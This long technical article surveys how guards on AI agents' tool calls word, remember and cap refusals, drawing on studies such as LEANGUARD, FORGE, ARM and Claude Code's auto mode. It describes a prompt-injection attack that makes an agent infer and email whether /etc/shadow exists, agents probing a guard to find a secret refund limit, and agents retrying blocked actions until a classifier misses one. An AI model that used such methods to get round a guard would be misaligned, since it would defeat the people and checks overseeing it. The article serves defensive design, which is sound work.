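
In a larger comparison using their LEANGUARD system, Sankar and colleagues gave five Qwen models 278 customer-service tasks each and ran every task with each of two kinds of refusal. A bare denial stated only that the call had not run. The other added the rule that the call broke and a hint, such as an instruction to ask the customer for confirmation.

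When denials included a reason and a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents repeated the same call after 22 percent of denials, down from 30 percent. They also recovered more often, meaning that they met the missing requirement and the guard then allowed the action. Agents recovered from 48 of 526 denied actions (9.1 percent) with the added information and from 34 of 620 (5.5 percent) without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

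The effect on whole tasks was less clear. The success rate rose from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When agents recovered an action, they went on to solve the task about three-quarters of the time with either kind of refusal, so the explanation seems to have helped by making recoveries more common rather than more useful.

Even with an explanation, agents failed to recover about nine in ten denied actions. Many of these had no remedy. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials from both conditions by what would have fixed them:

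| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool from its own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In 483 cases, or 30 percent, an earlier step or an approval was missing, and the guard could name the missing step without revealing any numerical limit. In the 344 cases with no remedy, the most useful message is that the agent should stop.

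Naming a step works especially well if the agent can take that step immediately. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested a guard called FORGE on a team of agents that look up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. Each new session had to obtain approval before requesting any data. Without the guard, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs. With it, no unauthorised requests went through. The guard blocked 40 requests and returned feedback, and the agent responsible for the lookups then called the approval tool and tried again. All 15 runs reached the correct conclusion, as they had without the guard, and the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

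In another of FORGE's tests, the guard stopped a coding agent from publishing changes until security scans had covered its latest edits. Telling the agent in the refusal to run the scans gives an attacker no way to avoid them.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on customer-service tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On tasks where the guard blocked at least one action, the success rate was higher than on the same tasks without a guard, by 31 percentage points for airline tasks and 8 points for retail tasks. These gains can't be credited to the feedback alone, because they did not test a guard that refused without giving a reason. Blocking a wrong booking could save a task even if the agent never learns the reason.

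### What these experiments did not measure

None of these studies measured how much the reason given in a refusal reveals about a secret limit. In both sets of customer-service tests, the agents had the written policy in their instructions from the start, so a refusal that cited a rule could remind them of it but couldn't leak it.

The results could hide a leak. An agent that receives "above the limit of 340" no longer needs to search for the limit, so it makes fewer blocked calls, which would look like an improvement by these studies' measures. A study of leakage would have to compare how closely a caller can estimate the limit after each kind of message.

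The agents in the MetaPermit experiment did not start with the guard's rules, but knowing them would have been little help to an attacker. Ma and colleagues tested this by adding text to 95 malicious calls. The text disclosed the five questions and the conditions for approval, and told the guard's model which answers to give. It changed the model's assessment of risk in 17 percent of cases, but the guard still allowed none of the calls. If a payment must go to someone Alice named, knowing that rule doesn't help Eve, because she can't change whom Alice named.

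Revealing a 340-dollar limit is risky because a caller who knows it can split a larger refund into payments that fit. The same risk arises whenever the reason for a refusal lets a caller satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose. A guard can ask the caller to identify the customer without this risk if it checks the identification itself. To reveal the payment limit without this risk, it must also add up the payments.

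Suggested corrections need the same care. In Sankar and colleagues' budget example, 40 units is the most the guard would still allow, so suggesting 40 to the agent would reveal the remaining budget in one reply. Their program tries up to 32 candidate corrections in order of preference, so listing amounts from largest to smallest would reveal the most. No agent in the tests saw the suggestions, and 64 of the 88 corrections sent a refund to the original payment method, which reveals no secret number.

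### The case for keeping reasons from the model

*KAIJU* (2026), a system for executing agents' tool calls, takes the opposite approach and keeps the guard's reasons from the model. The model therefore can't pass them on or use them to adjust its next attempt, though the operator can still read them in the guard's log. But an honest agent has to guess what went wrong, and the experiments above suggest that it will guess badly.

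Withholding the reason also doesn't hide the refusal. Chinaei cites an experiment by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred from blocks alone that something was monitoring them. His own paper concerns the more direct leak through a later call, described earlier.

In Chinaei's example, planted instructions tell an agent to read `/etc/shadow`, the file in which Linux systems store scrambled passwords. The guard denies the call. If the message is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists. The instructions then tell it to report this by email. The email contains nothing from the file, so a guard that only tracks where data came from would let it through. Chinaei calls this attack causality laundering. An attacker can disguise the leak further by having the agent use a calculator tool to turn the result into a number before sending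 it.

Chinaei's defence, ARM, keeps a graph of each run. Most such graphs record only completed calls and the data they returned, but ARM also adds a denied-action node for each refusal, which stores the tool, the arguments and the reason. It links that node to the next call with what Chinaei calls a counterfactual edge, because the call might have been different without the refusal. ARM refuses any call it can trace back to a denied action through such an edge.

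Chinaei evaluated ARM on three scenarios he wrote himself, and compared it with a simpler guard that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the run. ARM blocked all three attacks and the simpler guard blocked none. Only one scenario involved information from a denial. In the others, untrusted data passed through a second tool or came from one field of a record. He built each scenario around a feature the simpler guard lacked, so the result confirms that ARM's features work as designed. He didn't run large-scale tests with language models, and the three scenarios can't show how often ARM would block legitimate calls.

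ARM could block many legitimate calls. Nobody can observe whether a refusal influenced the model's reasoning, so ARM treats the next call as suspect whatever it contains. Suppose the refund guard refuses a $900 refund and the agent then asks a supervisor for approval. Under the rule as published, ARM would refuse that request too, although it is the call the shop most wants the agent to make. A shop using ARM would at least need an exception for escalation. It would also need to make sure the escalation tool can't message outsiders, or the exception would reopen the leak.

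ARM can also miss a leak that appears only after several more calls. Chinaei acknowledges both kinds of mistake and suggests refinements such as an adjustable time window. A wider window would catch more delayed leaks but would also treat more harmless calls as suspect.

### Refusals that the caller could have predicted

*Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) studies a similar problem in databases. A program called an auditor protects a database of private values. People may ask statistical questions about the data, and the auditor refuses a question if the answer would reveal an individual's value.

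Suppose three employees have salaries a, b and c, measured in thousands of dollars a month. Someone asks for the highest of the three, and the auditor answers 10. That is safe, because any of the three could be the one who earns 10. The same person then asks for the higher of a and b. There are two possibilities:

- If a or b is 10, the answer is 10. It doesn't show which of them earns that amount, so the auditor gives it.
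- If both are below 10, the answer is a lower number, such as 8. Only c could then be 10, so the auditor refuses.

The auditor refuses only in the second case, so the refusal withholds the number 8 but reveals that c is 10, which is the salary it was meant to hide.

The remedy is to decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. The auditor considers every answer consistent with what the person already knows, and refuses if any of them would reveal a salary. After the first answer of 10, the higher of a and b might be 8, which would reveal c. The auditor therefore always refuses the second question, even if a is 10 and the true answer would have been harmless.

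Anyone who knows the auditor's method and its earlier answers could predict this refusal by running the same procedure, which is why the method is called simulatable. Because the refusal is predictable, it reveals nothing new about the data. The drawback is that the auditor refuses some questions it could have answered safely.

The same idea exposes a weakness in Chinaei's example. The guard refuses to read `/etc/shadow` because the path matches a list of protected names. It doesn't check whether the file exists, so it would also refuse on a computer without the file. The email stating that the file exists would then be a guess. The refusal reveals only that the name is on the list, which is no secret if the list is public. It would leak the file's existence only if the guard checked for the file first and replied differently when it was missing.

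In LEANGUARD's customer-service tests, 268 of the blocked calls involved an order, account or other record that the customer did not own. A reply of "this order belongs to another customer" would confirm that the order number is genuine. A guard can avoid this by searching only the identified customer's own orders. Its decision then doesn't depend on anyone else's data, so it gives the same reply for somebody else's order as for a number that doesn't exist. The current HTTP standard similarly lets a server answer a forbidden request with status 404 ("not found") instead of 403.

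### When the rule itself is the secret

Simulatable auditing protects the salaries but not the auditor's rule, which can be public. In the refund example, the rule is secret, so the method doesn't directly apply. A guard that enforces a limit of 340 dollars must allow 340 and refuse 341. A caller who doesn't know the limit can't predict those responses, so they give the caller information about it.

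As the binary search showed, a caller can learn up to one bit of information about the limit from whether a request is allowed or refused. Careless wording can reveal more, but no wording can hide what the caller learns from the outcome itself.

The shop could make the guard's refusals predictable by announcing that a supervisor must review every refund above 100 dollars, and having the supervisor privately apply the 340-dollar limit. Anyone could then predict which calls the guard will refuse, so its refusals would no longer reveal the 340-dollar limit. The supervisor's decisions still would, but a person who receives requests for 500, 250 and 375 dollars on the same order is likely to notice the pattern. The supervisor would also have to review the refunds between 100 and 340 dollars that the guard used to allow on its own.

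The guard can also limit how often an agent can test it, for instance by storing a refusal and applying it to later calls for the same order. Changing the wording of a refusal affects only how much each test reveals.

### Choosing the words

For the refund shop, these considerations lead to different replies for different problems.

| Problem | Reply to the agent |
|---|---|
| The customer is not identified | "Not refunded. Identify the customer, then send the same call again." |
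| The refund exceeds a public limit | "Not refunded. The limit is 340 dollars per order. Ask a supervisor about a larger refund." |
| The refund breaks a secret rule | "Refused. No money was refunded. Do not try again for this order. You may ask a supervisor, quoting decision d-7f3a." |
| The order belongs to someone else or does not exist | "No order with that number is available for this customer." |

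If the agent can meet a missing precondition, the refusal should name the required step and say that the agent can then repeat the original call unchanged, so that it doesn't also lower the amount. The guard should check these preconditions before it checks a secret limit, because the order of the checks can reveal the limit even if the wording doesn't.

Suppose the guard checks the limit first, and a caller who hasn't identified the customer asks for 500 dollars. The guard replies "Refused". The caller then asks for 250 dollars, and the guard replies "Identify the customer". The first reply means the amount is over the limit and the second means it isn't, so the caller can complete the ten-call search without any payment going out. If the guard checks identity first, every amount gets the same reply until the caller has identified the customer.

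A guard that lists every broken rule creates the same leak. The amount rule would appear in the list for a 500-dollar request but not for a 250-dollar one. LEANGUARD's feedback includes the identifier of every failed rule, which did no harm in its customer-service tests because the agents already had the policy. A guard with a secret rule should leave that rule out of the list and check it only after the caller has met the public requirements.

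A refusal should never include a secret limit, the amount by which a request exceeds it, or a graded phrase such as "slightly too high". All secret rules should produce the same reply, so that the caller can't tell whether a request was refused because of its amount or because of, say, suspected fraud. The fields around the text need to match as well. If `permitted_next_step` is "request_approval" only when the amount is too high, the caller can infer the reason from that field.

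The name of a rule, or the evidence attached to a refusal, can also reveal a limit. An error code containing the rule name `refund_max_340` would reveal the limit however vague the message was. Decision identifiers should therefore be random, and the full explanation, including the evidence, should stay in the log. One of FORGE's rules blocks an email to an outsider if the agent has read both untrusted text and sensitive data. A complete account of how that rule applied would show which file the company considers sensitive.

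Secrecy may be worthwhile for a threshold that triggers a fraud check, because people who knew the threshold would stay just below it. Secrecy is much less useful for a limit on single refunds, because an agent can get around the limit by splitting the refund, even without knowing the exact figure. Once a cap on the total refunded per order prevents this, the shop can tell the agent the limit.

The best place for a public limit is the tool's definition, which the agent reads before it makes a call. The refund agent could then take a 900-dollar refund straight to a supervisor without first being refused, and it would have no reason to experiment. If the shop changes the limit, it has to update the definition and the guard together, or the agent will run into refusals that the definition doesn't explain.

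If a record's existence is sensitive, the guard should give the same reply whether the record is forbidden or absent, and that reply should be true in both cases. "This order does not exist" would be false for another customer's order, and an agent might repeat it in good faith to someone who had only logged in with the wrong account. "No order with that number is available for this customer" is true either way, and it gives the customer a reason to check both the number and the account.

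The two cases should also match in their status codes, their fields and, as far as possible, their response times. If the guard answers immediately for a number that doesn't exist but takes half a second to check the owner of a real order, a caller can tell them apart without reading the message. Identical replies are unnecessary if existence isn't sensitive. An agent looking for a file in its own project should be able to tell a mistyped name from a file it isn't allowed to open, because correcting the name only helps if the name was wrong.

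## How the guarded system makes a refusal hold

The example refusal for order 5512 includes the field `retryable: false` and the sentence "Do not try another amount", but the agent can ignore both. If it asks for 450 dollars anyway and the guard evaluates the new call without considering the earlier refusal, the answer narrows the range of possible limits. Whether the refusal holds therefore depends on how the guard and the harness handle that next call.

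Better-worded denials reduce repeated attempts but don't end them. In the customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when denials gave no explanation, or about 1.9 attempts per action. It still made 1.4 attempts per action when denials included a reason and a hint. Software can enforce a stop without the model's cooperation, which is why Munirathinam's harness ended all 120 runs that contained a halt notice.

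### A refusal that the guard remembers

A standing refusal is a refusal that the guard remembers and applies to every later call within its scope, until someone with authority lifts it. The guard needs a key, a short record of what the refusal covers. For the refund shop, the key has four parts:

- the customer's account
- the goal, which is to give money or its equivalent back to the customer
- the group of tools that can achieve the goal, here refunds and store credit
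- the target, order 5512

The amount is not part of the key, so calls for 900, 450 and 300 dollars on this order all have the same key. The guard then handles each call as follows:

1. It checks the public preconditions, such as whether the agent has identified the customer. If one is missing, the guard names the missing step and records nothing, because the agent may meet the precondition and repeat the call.
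2. It builds the key from the call and the shop's own records.
3. It looks for a standing refusal with that key. If it finds one, it returns the same refusal with the same decision identifier and never compares the amount with the limit.
4. If it finds none, it compares the amount with the limit and lets the tool run if the amount is within it.
5. If the amount is too high, the guard stores the key, a decision identifier and the time, and only then sends the refusal to the agent.

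The guard makes an exception at step 3 for a call that a supervisor has approved with exactly those arguments. The supervisor can therefore allow the 900-dollar refund without reopening the order to refunds of other amounts.

Steps 3 to 5 have to run as a single operation for each key. An agent can request several tool calls at once, and if the guard checks two of them before it has stored a refusal for either, the agent gets two answers about the limit. The guard should also determine the goal from the tool and the order rather than from the agent's description. Otherwise, an agent that called store credit a "goodwill gesture" would get a new key.

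Later refusals under the same key reveal nothing new about the limit. After the guard refuses 900 dollars, the limit could be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 899. If the agent then asks for 450 dollars, the standing refusal makes the guard refuse whether the limit is 200 or 700. Because P(refused | limit = L) = 1 for every L from 0 to 899, the reply leaves the probability of each limit unchanged. The agent could have predicted the reply, as in simulatable auditing, and all 900 limits remain possible however many amounts it tries.

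The protection depends on the choice of key, and a shop can get it wrong in both directions.

| Choice of key | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Includes the amount | A call for 450 dollars has a new key, so the guard judges it afresh |
| Names one tool instead of a group | The agent can offer store credit instead |
| Includes the session | The refusal disappears when a new conversation starts |
| Uses the order number exactly as typed | "5512" and "#5512" have different keys |
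| Contains only the customer's account | The customer can't get a valid refund for another order |
| Contains only the tool | One customer's refusal blocks refunds for everyone |

The first four keys are too narrow and let the search continue. The last two are too broad and block refunds the shop has no objection to. A key must also leave out the approval tool, or the agent can't escalate.

Keys are easier to design for an agent that issues refunds than for one that runs shell commands. A refund has an order number, but thousands of different commands can send the same file to an outside server. A guard for a shell agent might have to use a classifier to decide whether a new command has the same purpose as a refused one, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

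Even a well-chosen key doesn't fully protect a limit that applies to every order. Refusals for orders 5512 and 5600 have different keys, but both reveal something about that limit, so the shop also has to count refusals across orders.

### How many refusals a search needs

A refusal budget is the number of refusals an agent may receive before the harness stops the run or hands it to a person. A standing refusal acts as a budget of one refusal per key, because only the first refusal for a key gives the agent new information.

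The effect of a budget follows from counting the possible sequences of answers. Suppose an agent makes up to n calls and the run ends at refusal number d. The binomial coefficient C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n calls the guard refuses. The number of different sequences the agent could see, and therefore the largest number of limits it can tell apart, is

N(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

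A well-planned search reaches this maximum. If the guard refuses the first call, the agent has n − 1 calls and d − 1 refusals left. If the guard allows it, the agent has n − 1 calls and all d refusals left. So N(n, d) = N(n − 1, d − 1) + N(n − 1, d), and the agent can choose its first amount so that each group of remaining limits is small enough to finish. For 1,001 possible limits, the numbers are:

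| Refusals allowed | Calls needed in the worst case | Limits that many calls can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 19 | 1,160 |
| 2 | 45 | 1,036 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Capping refusals at five adds only one call to an agent's search for the guard's limit, while capping them at one makes the search 100 times longer. With only one refusal allowed, the agent can't skip any amounts, so it has to start at one dollar and go up a dollar at a time until the guard refuses.

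A small refusal budget hides the limit well but doesn't protect the shop's money. With the limit at 340 dollars, the slow climb takes 341 calls, and the guard allows the first 340. If each allowed call makes a payment, the payments total 57,970 dollars. A budget on refusals pushes a searching agent towards calls that the guard allows, so the shop needs a limit on those as well.

The table shows what an agent needs to find the exact limit, but a search that is cut short still narrows the limit to a range. The guard refused calls 1, 3, 5 and 9 of the ten-call search for the 340-dollar limit. A budget of three refusals would have ended that search at call 5, with 31 possible limits left, and a budget of two would have ended it at call 3, with 125 left.

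No two of those four refusals came in a row. A counter of consecutive refusals resets to zero after each allowed call, so it would never have risen above one, and a harness that stopped the agent after three refusals in a row would have allowed the whole search. The harness should count total refusals instead.

The guarded system should also count refusals separately for each goal, because an agent on a long task can run into many unrelated refusals for good reasons. In the restricted coding tasks that Davidovich and colleagues studied, a limit of three refusals for the whole run could have stopped agents that went on to finish by a permitted route.

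All sessions and subagents that work on the same goal need to share one refusal counter. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to handle part of a job. If three subagents each have a budget of one refusal and report to the same parent, they have three refusals between them, and the number of calls needed to find the guard's limit falls from 1,000 to 19.

A second counter for each account can track refusals across different orders. The limit still won't stay secret forever, because the shop's agent serves many customers. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, it will gradually learn from ordinary work the largest refund that went through and the smallest that didn't. A refusal budget can't prevent this unless the shop is willing to stop the agent's normal work.

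### A limit on the total

A cumulative limit caps the total across all calls, so it works even if the agent knows the exact figure. For each order, the guard records the total already refunded and allows a new call only if the new total would be at most 340 dollars. The agent therefore cannot refund more than 340 dollars on order 5512 without a supervisor's approval.

An agent can still find a cumulative limit if it accounts for its earlier payments. It can run the same ten-call search on running totals and get the same ten answers, but the payments then add up to exactly 340 dollars, compared with 1,903 under a limit on single refunds. Climbing from one dollar can't pay out more than 340 dollars either.

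The guard has to reserve the money before the payment starts. Otherwise, if two calls for 340 dollars arrived at the same time, the guard would check each against a total of zero and allow both. If the payment system confirms that a payment failed, the guard releases the reserved amount. After a timeout, it should keep the reservation until someone has checked whether the customer received the money.

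The total should include store credit and anything else of value the agent can give for the order. With a cap of $340 per order, a customer with 20 orders could still receive $6,800, so the shop may want a second cap for each account. A daily cap for the whole shop would also limit losses if a faulty agent made small, individually valid refunds to thousands of customers.

Cumulative limits suit only harm that builds up in countable units. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file or reveals a password, the first success does all the damage. For such actions, the guard must get the first decision right and make its refusal hold.

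### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews what Claude Code is about to do. Anthropic has published auto mode's error rates and its rules for repeated refusals. The company released the mode as a research preview in March 2026 and to all users in July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By November it was the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or VS Code (Anthropic, *Permission modes*). Non-interactive runs, which have no user present, start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise.

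Claude Code applies fixed rules before the classifier. A deny rule blocks an action, while most file reads and most edits in the project folder go through without review. The classifier judges most of the remaining actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or, generally, tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it.

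The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured how often each version blocked harmless actions (false positives) and how often it missed dangerous ones (false negatives).

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
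| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

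When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result. In Anthropic's original design, the result included an instruction to accept the boundary in good faith, look for a safer way and not try to get around the block. In most sessions, the stated reason is now only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

Claude Code also counts refusals and responds after three in a row or 20 in total. These thresholds were still the same in November 2026, and users can't change them. The total lasts for the whole session and resets only after it reaches 20 and triggers the response.

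When the number of blocked actions reached the threshold, Claude Code originally stopped the agent and asked the user, or ended the run if no user was there. In an interactive session, it now pauses auto mode and asks the user about each action until the user approves one. In a non-interactive run that has no way to ask anyone, Claude can now keep working however many actions are blocked, though the blocked actions still don't run.

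An unattended agent can therefore keep submitting new versions of a blocked action to a classifier that sometimes errs. If the classifier missed 17 percent of dangerous actions independently on each try, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43 percent after three tries and 98 percent after 20. Real tries resemble one another, so these figures are too high, but the risk still grows with the number of tries. A deny rule doesn't have this weakness because it always gives the same command the same answer.

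The thresholds would not interrupt a search for a numerical limit either, because four refusals, none consecutive, are well short of both. Anthropic built auto mode to stop destructive actions and data leaks, not to hide such a limit, so this is not a defect. But the thresholds would provide almost no protection if a developer copied them into the refund guard.

Auto mode can enforce something close to a standing refusal. If a user writes "don't push" (don't upload changes to the shared repository), the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction in a later message. The agent can't lift it by judging that some condition has been met. However, the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at each check, not by consulting a stored rule, so the restriction can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone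 who needs a guarantee.

Approvals are similarly narrow. The user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action, and the classifier will block the next one of the same kind.

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human review. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

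Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Across all these tests, which Anthropic either ran or commissioned, the final version missed between 5.7 and 17 percent of dangerous actions.

### Retry caps in other guards

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar guard in Codex. Codex treats a denial differently from an ordinary error in its sandbox, the restricted environment where it runs commands. It gives the agent the reason for the denial and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround or indirect route. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews.

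In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, the guard reviewed 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Seven cases are too few to support a rate, but the agent's behaviour in them matched the instruction.

Two research systems use a smaller cap. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested a guard on an agent that operates a computer through its screen. If the guard rejects a proposed action, the agent gets the reason and may revise the action up to twice. If the guard also rejects the second revision, the run ends and counts as a failure.

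The researchers tested this on 45 tasks in which an easy shortcut would cause damage, such as deleting a user's whole browsing history instead of the entries for one website. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the guard used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both from 2025. Without the guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the guard, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the cap ended the other two runs.

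Without the guard, one of those two tasks had ended unsafely and the other safely, which means the cap prevented one harmful result and spoiled one good one. In the 15 runs that still ended unsafely, the guard had approved every action the agent carried out, so the cap never stopped them.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also allows two corrective retries, but the run can continue afterwards. If the agent still hasn't fixed the problem, the guard permanently blocks the tool call and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback. If the block covers only that exact call, the agent can still send a different one toward the same goal, so this design needs a refusal scope too.

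With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guard turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes (19.9 percent) and two of 429 successful ones into failures (0.5 percent). The paper calls the second figure the false positive rate, but it excludes any mistaken block that the agent overcame within its two retries, so the guard may have blocked correct calls more often. The guard looked mainly for missing arguments, skipped steps and redundant calls. These are errors in the sense used here, for which a corrected retry is the right response, so the results provide little evidence about actions that a policy forbids.

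| Guard | When the cap applies | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | The user decides, or an unattended run continues |
| Codex's Auto-review | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The agent's turn ends |
| OSGuard | 3 rejected proposals at the same point in a task | The run ends as a failure |
| GuardianAgentBench | A call and 2 retries, all rejected | The guard blocks the call for good and alerts a person |

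None of these caps would interrupt the ten-call search. They are suited to stopping an agent that keeps retrying the same forbidden action, and a short consecutive limit works well for that.

### When the refusal was a mistake

The main objection to lasting refusals is that guards make mistakes, and a lasting refusal makes each mistake more disruptive. Anthropic gave this as its reason for letting the agent continue after a block. Its guard has a false positive rate of 0.4 percent. If errors are independent, a session with 200 harmless calls has a 55 percent chance of at least one mistaken block, so a guard that ended the session at every block would cut short more than half of such sessions. With Anthropic's design, the agent usually needs only one retry after a false positive.

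A session can continue while a refusal stands. If the refusal is keyed to order 5512, a mistake delays one refund, and the agent can keep helping that customer with other orders and serve other customers. A narrower key makes a mistaken refusal less disruptive, as long as it still covers every amount and tool that would serve the same goal.

A guard can also recheck its decision before it makes a refusal last. Auto mode's second stage does something similar and cuts false positives from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. The guard controls how often this check runs, whereas an agent can retry without limit. But the same table shows that the second stage also misses more dangerous actions. A second check is pointless for a fixed limit of 340 dollars, because the comparison always gives the same result.

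The user can correct the mistakes that remain. Claude Code keeps a list of recent denials, and the user can mark one for retry. Claude Code then tells the agent that it may try that call again. If the classifier keeps blocking the same harmless destination, the user can add it to a list of trusted destinations so that the agent doesn't need a new appeal every time.

People become unreliable judges when they have to decide too often. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. In the study with paid testers, the share of dangerous commands they caught fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Users do look more closely at some requests, and they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude submits for approval. An appeal should therefore be rare and should show the supervisor the amount, the order and the earlier attempts, so that the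 supervisor doesn't approve it without thinking.

A third way to limit the downside is to let the refusal expire. Expiry makes more sense when the reason may disappear, as with a fraud warning that holds for a day, than for a fixed limit, which will be the same tomorrow. Each expiry also lets the agent test the limit again. The ten-call search meets four refusals before its last call, so if all its calls concern the same order, it has to wait for four expiries. That takes four days if each refusal lasts 24 hours, but only 20 minutes if each lasts five minutes.

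The guard can instead end the refusal when a relevant fact changes, for instance when the shop raises its limit or corrects the order's purchase date. An honest agent then gets a new decision as soon as one is justified, and no agent can get one just by waiting.

### Estimating the harm when an agent may try again

A company choosing between ending a run and letting the agent try again needs to know how much harm would remain under each option. Its existing logs can answer part of this. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a company can learn from logs before it installs a stricter gate. In the paper's setup, a second model gives each proposed call a risk score, and the gate acts if the score is above a threshold. A stopping gate ends the run, while a retry gate refuses the call and lets the agent continue.

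Suppose the refund shop has logs from a period when its guard allowed every call. To predict the effect of a new gate, an analyst can replay each logged run and look for the first call that the gate would have blocked. If there is none, the run would have gone as logged. If a stopping gate blocks a call, the run would have ended there, and the analyst counts only the harm done before that call. If a retry gate blocks a call, the analyst can't predict the rest of the run from the log. The log records that the 900-dollar refund went through, but not what the agent would have done after a refusal. The agent might have asked a supervisor or sent two refunds of 450 dollars.

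One shortcut is to treat every refusal as the end of the run. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 7,200 logged runs of an agent that executed commands in a sandbox, and defined harm as an executed violation of the sandbox's policy. They compared two retry gates, the first of which blocked something in 14 percent of runs and the second in 41 percent. They then ran the agent with each gate in place.

| Estimate of the share of runs with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
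|---|---|---|
| No gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| What the log alone can establish | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Counting each refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Rerunning the agent from the point of refusal | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Actual runs with the gate in place | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Counting refusals as stops made both gates look safer than they were, by 4.3 and 6.5 percentage points. This count assumes that no harm follows a refusal, but the agents carried on and some later broke the policy. Compared with having no gate, the first gate reduced harm by a little over half as much as estimated from this count, and the second by about three-quarters as much. The figures imply that roughly three in ten of the runs that the first gate interrupted went on to cause harm that a stop would have prevented.

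The error was large enough to change a decision. Zhao and colleagues had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could be confident that harm was at most 25 percent and that the agent still completed at least 37 percent of its tasks. The first gate would have passed if refusals were counted as stops, but it failed in the actual runs. The log alone was not enough to decide whether either gate passed, because the range of possible harm for each gate included values on both sides of 25 percent.

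The more accurate method was to rerun only the part missing from the log. The researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before each high-scoring call. They restored that state, gave the agent the refusal and let it continue. The estimates led to the same two decisions as the actual runs, and the reruns needed 15 percent as many agent calls as testing both gates in full.

A company can use this method only if it prepares its logs and saved states beforehand. It has to record when any harm occurred during a run, because harm before the refusal would have happened anyway. In a separate test of a stopping gate, Zhao and colleagues could certify that harm was at most 6.4 percent with this timing in the log, compared with at most 15.9 percent without it. While collecting the data, the company also has to keep the agent unaware of the planned gate. When the researchers announced the gate in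 the agent's instructions, the agent gave up more often than they had predicted from the logs.

The agents in these experiments ran on open-weight models with 14 and 27 billion parameters and were not trying to evade oversight. An agent that worked harder to get past a refusal could cause more harm after it, which would make the shortcut less accurate. The gates also judged calls by a risk score, so the experiments don't measure how much a standing refusal would have reduced the remaining harm. The refund shop could measure this with the same method, by restoring each run at the first refusal and continuing it twice, once with a guard that keeps no record of its refusals and once with a guard that does.
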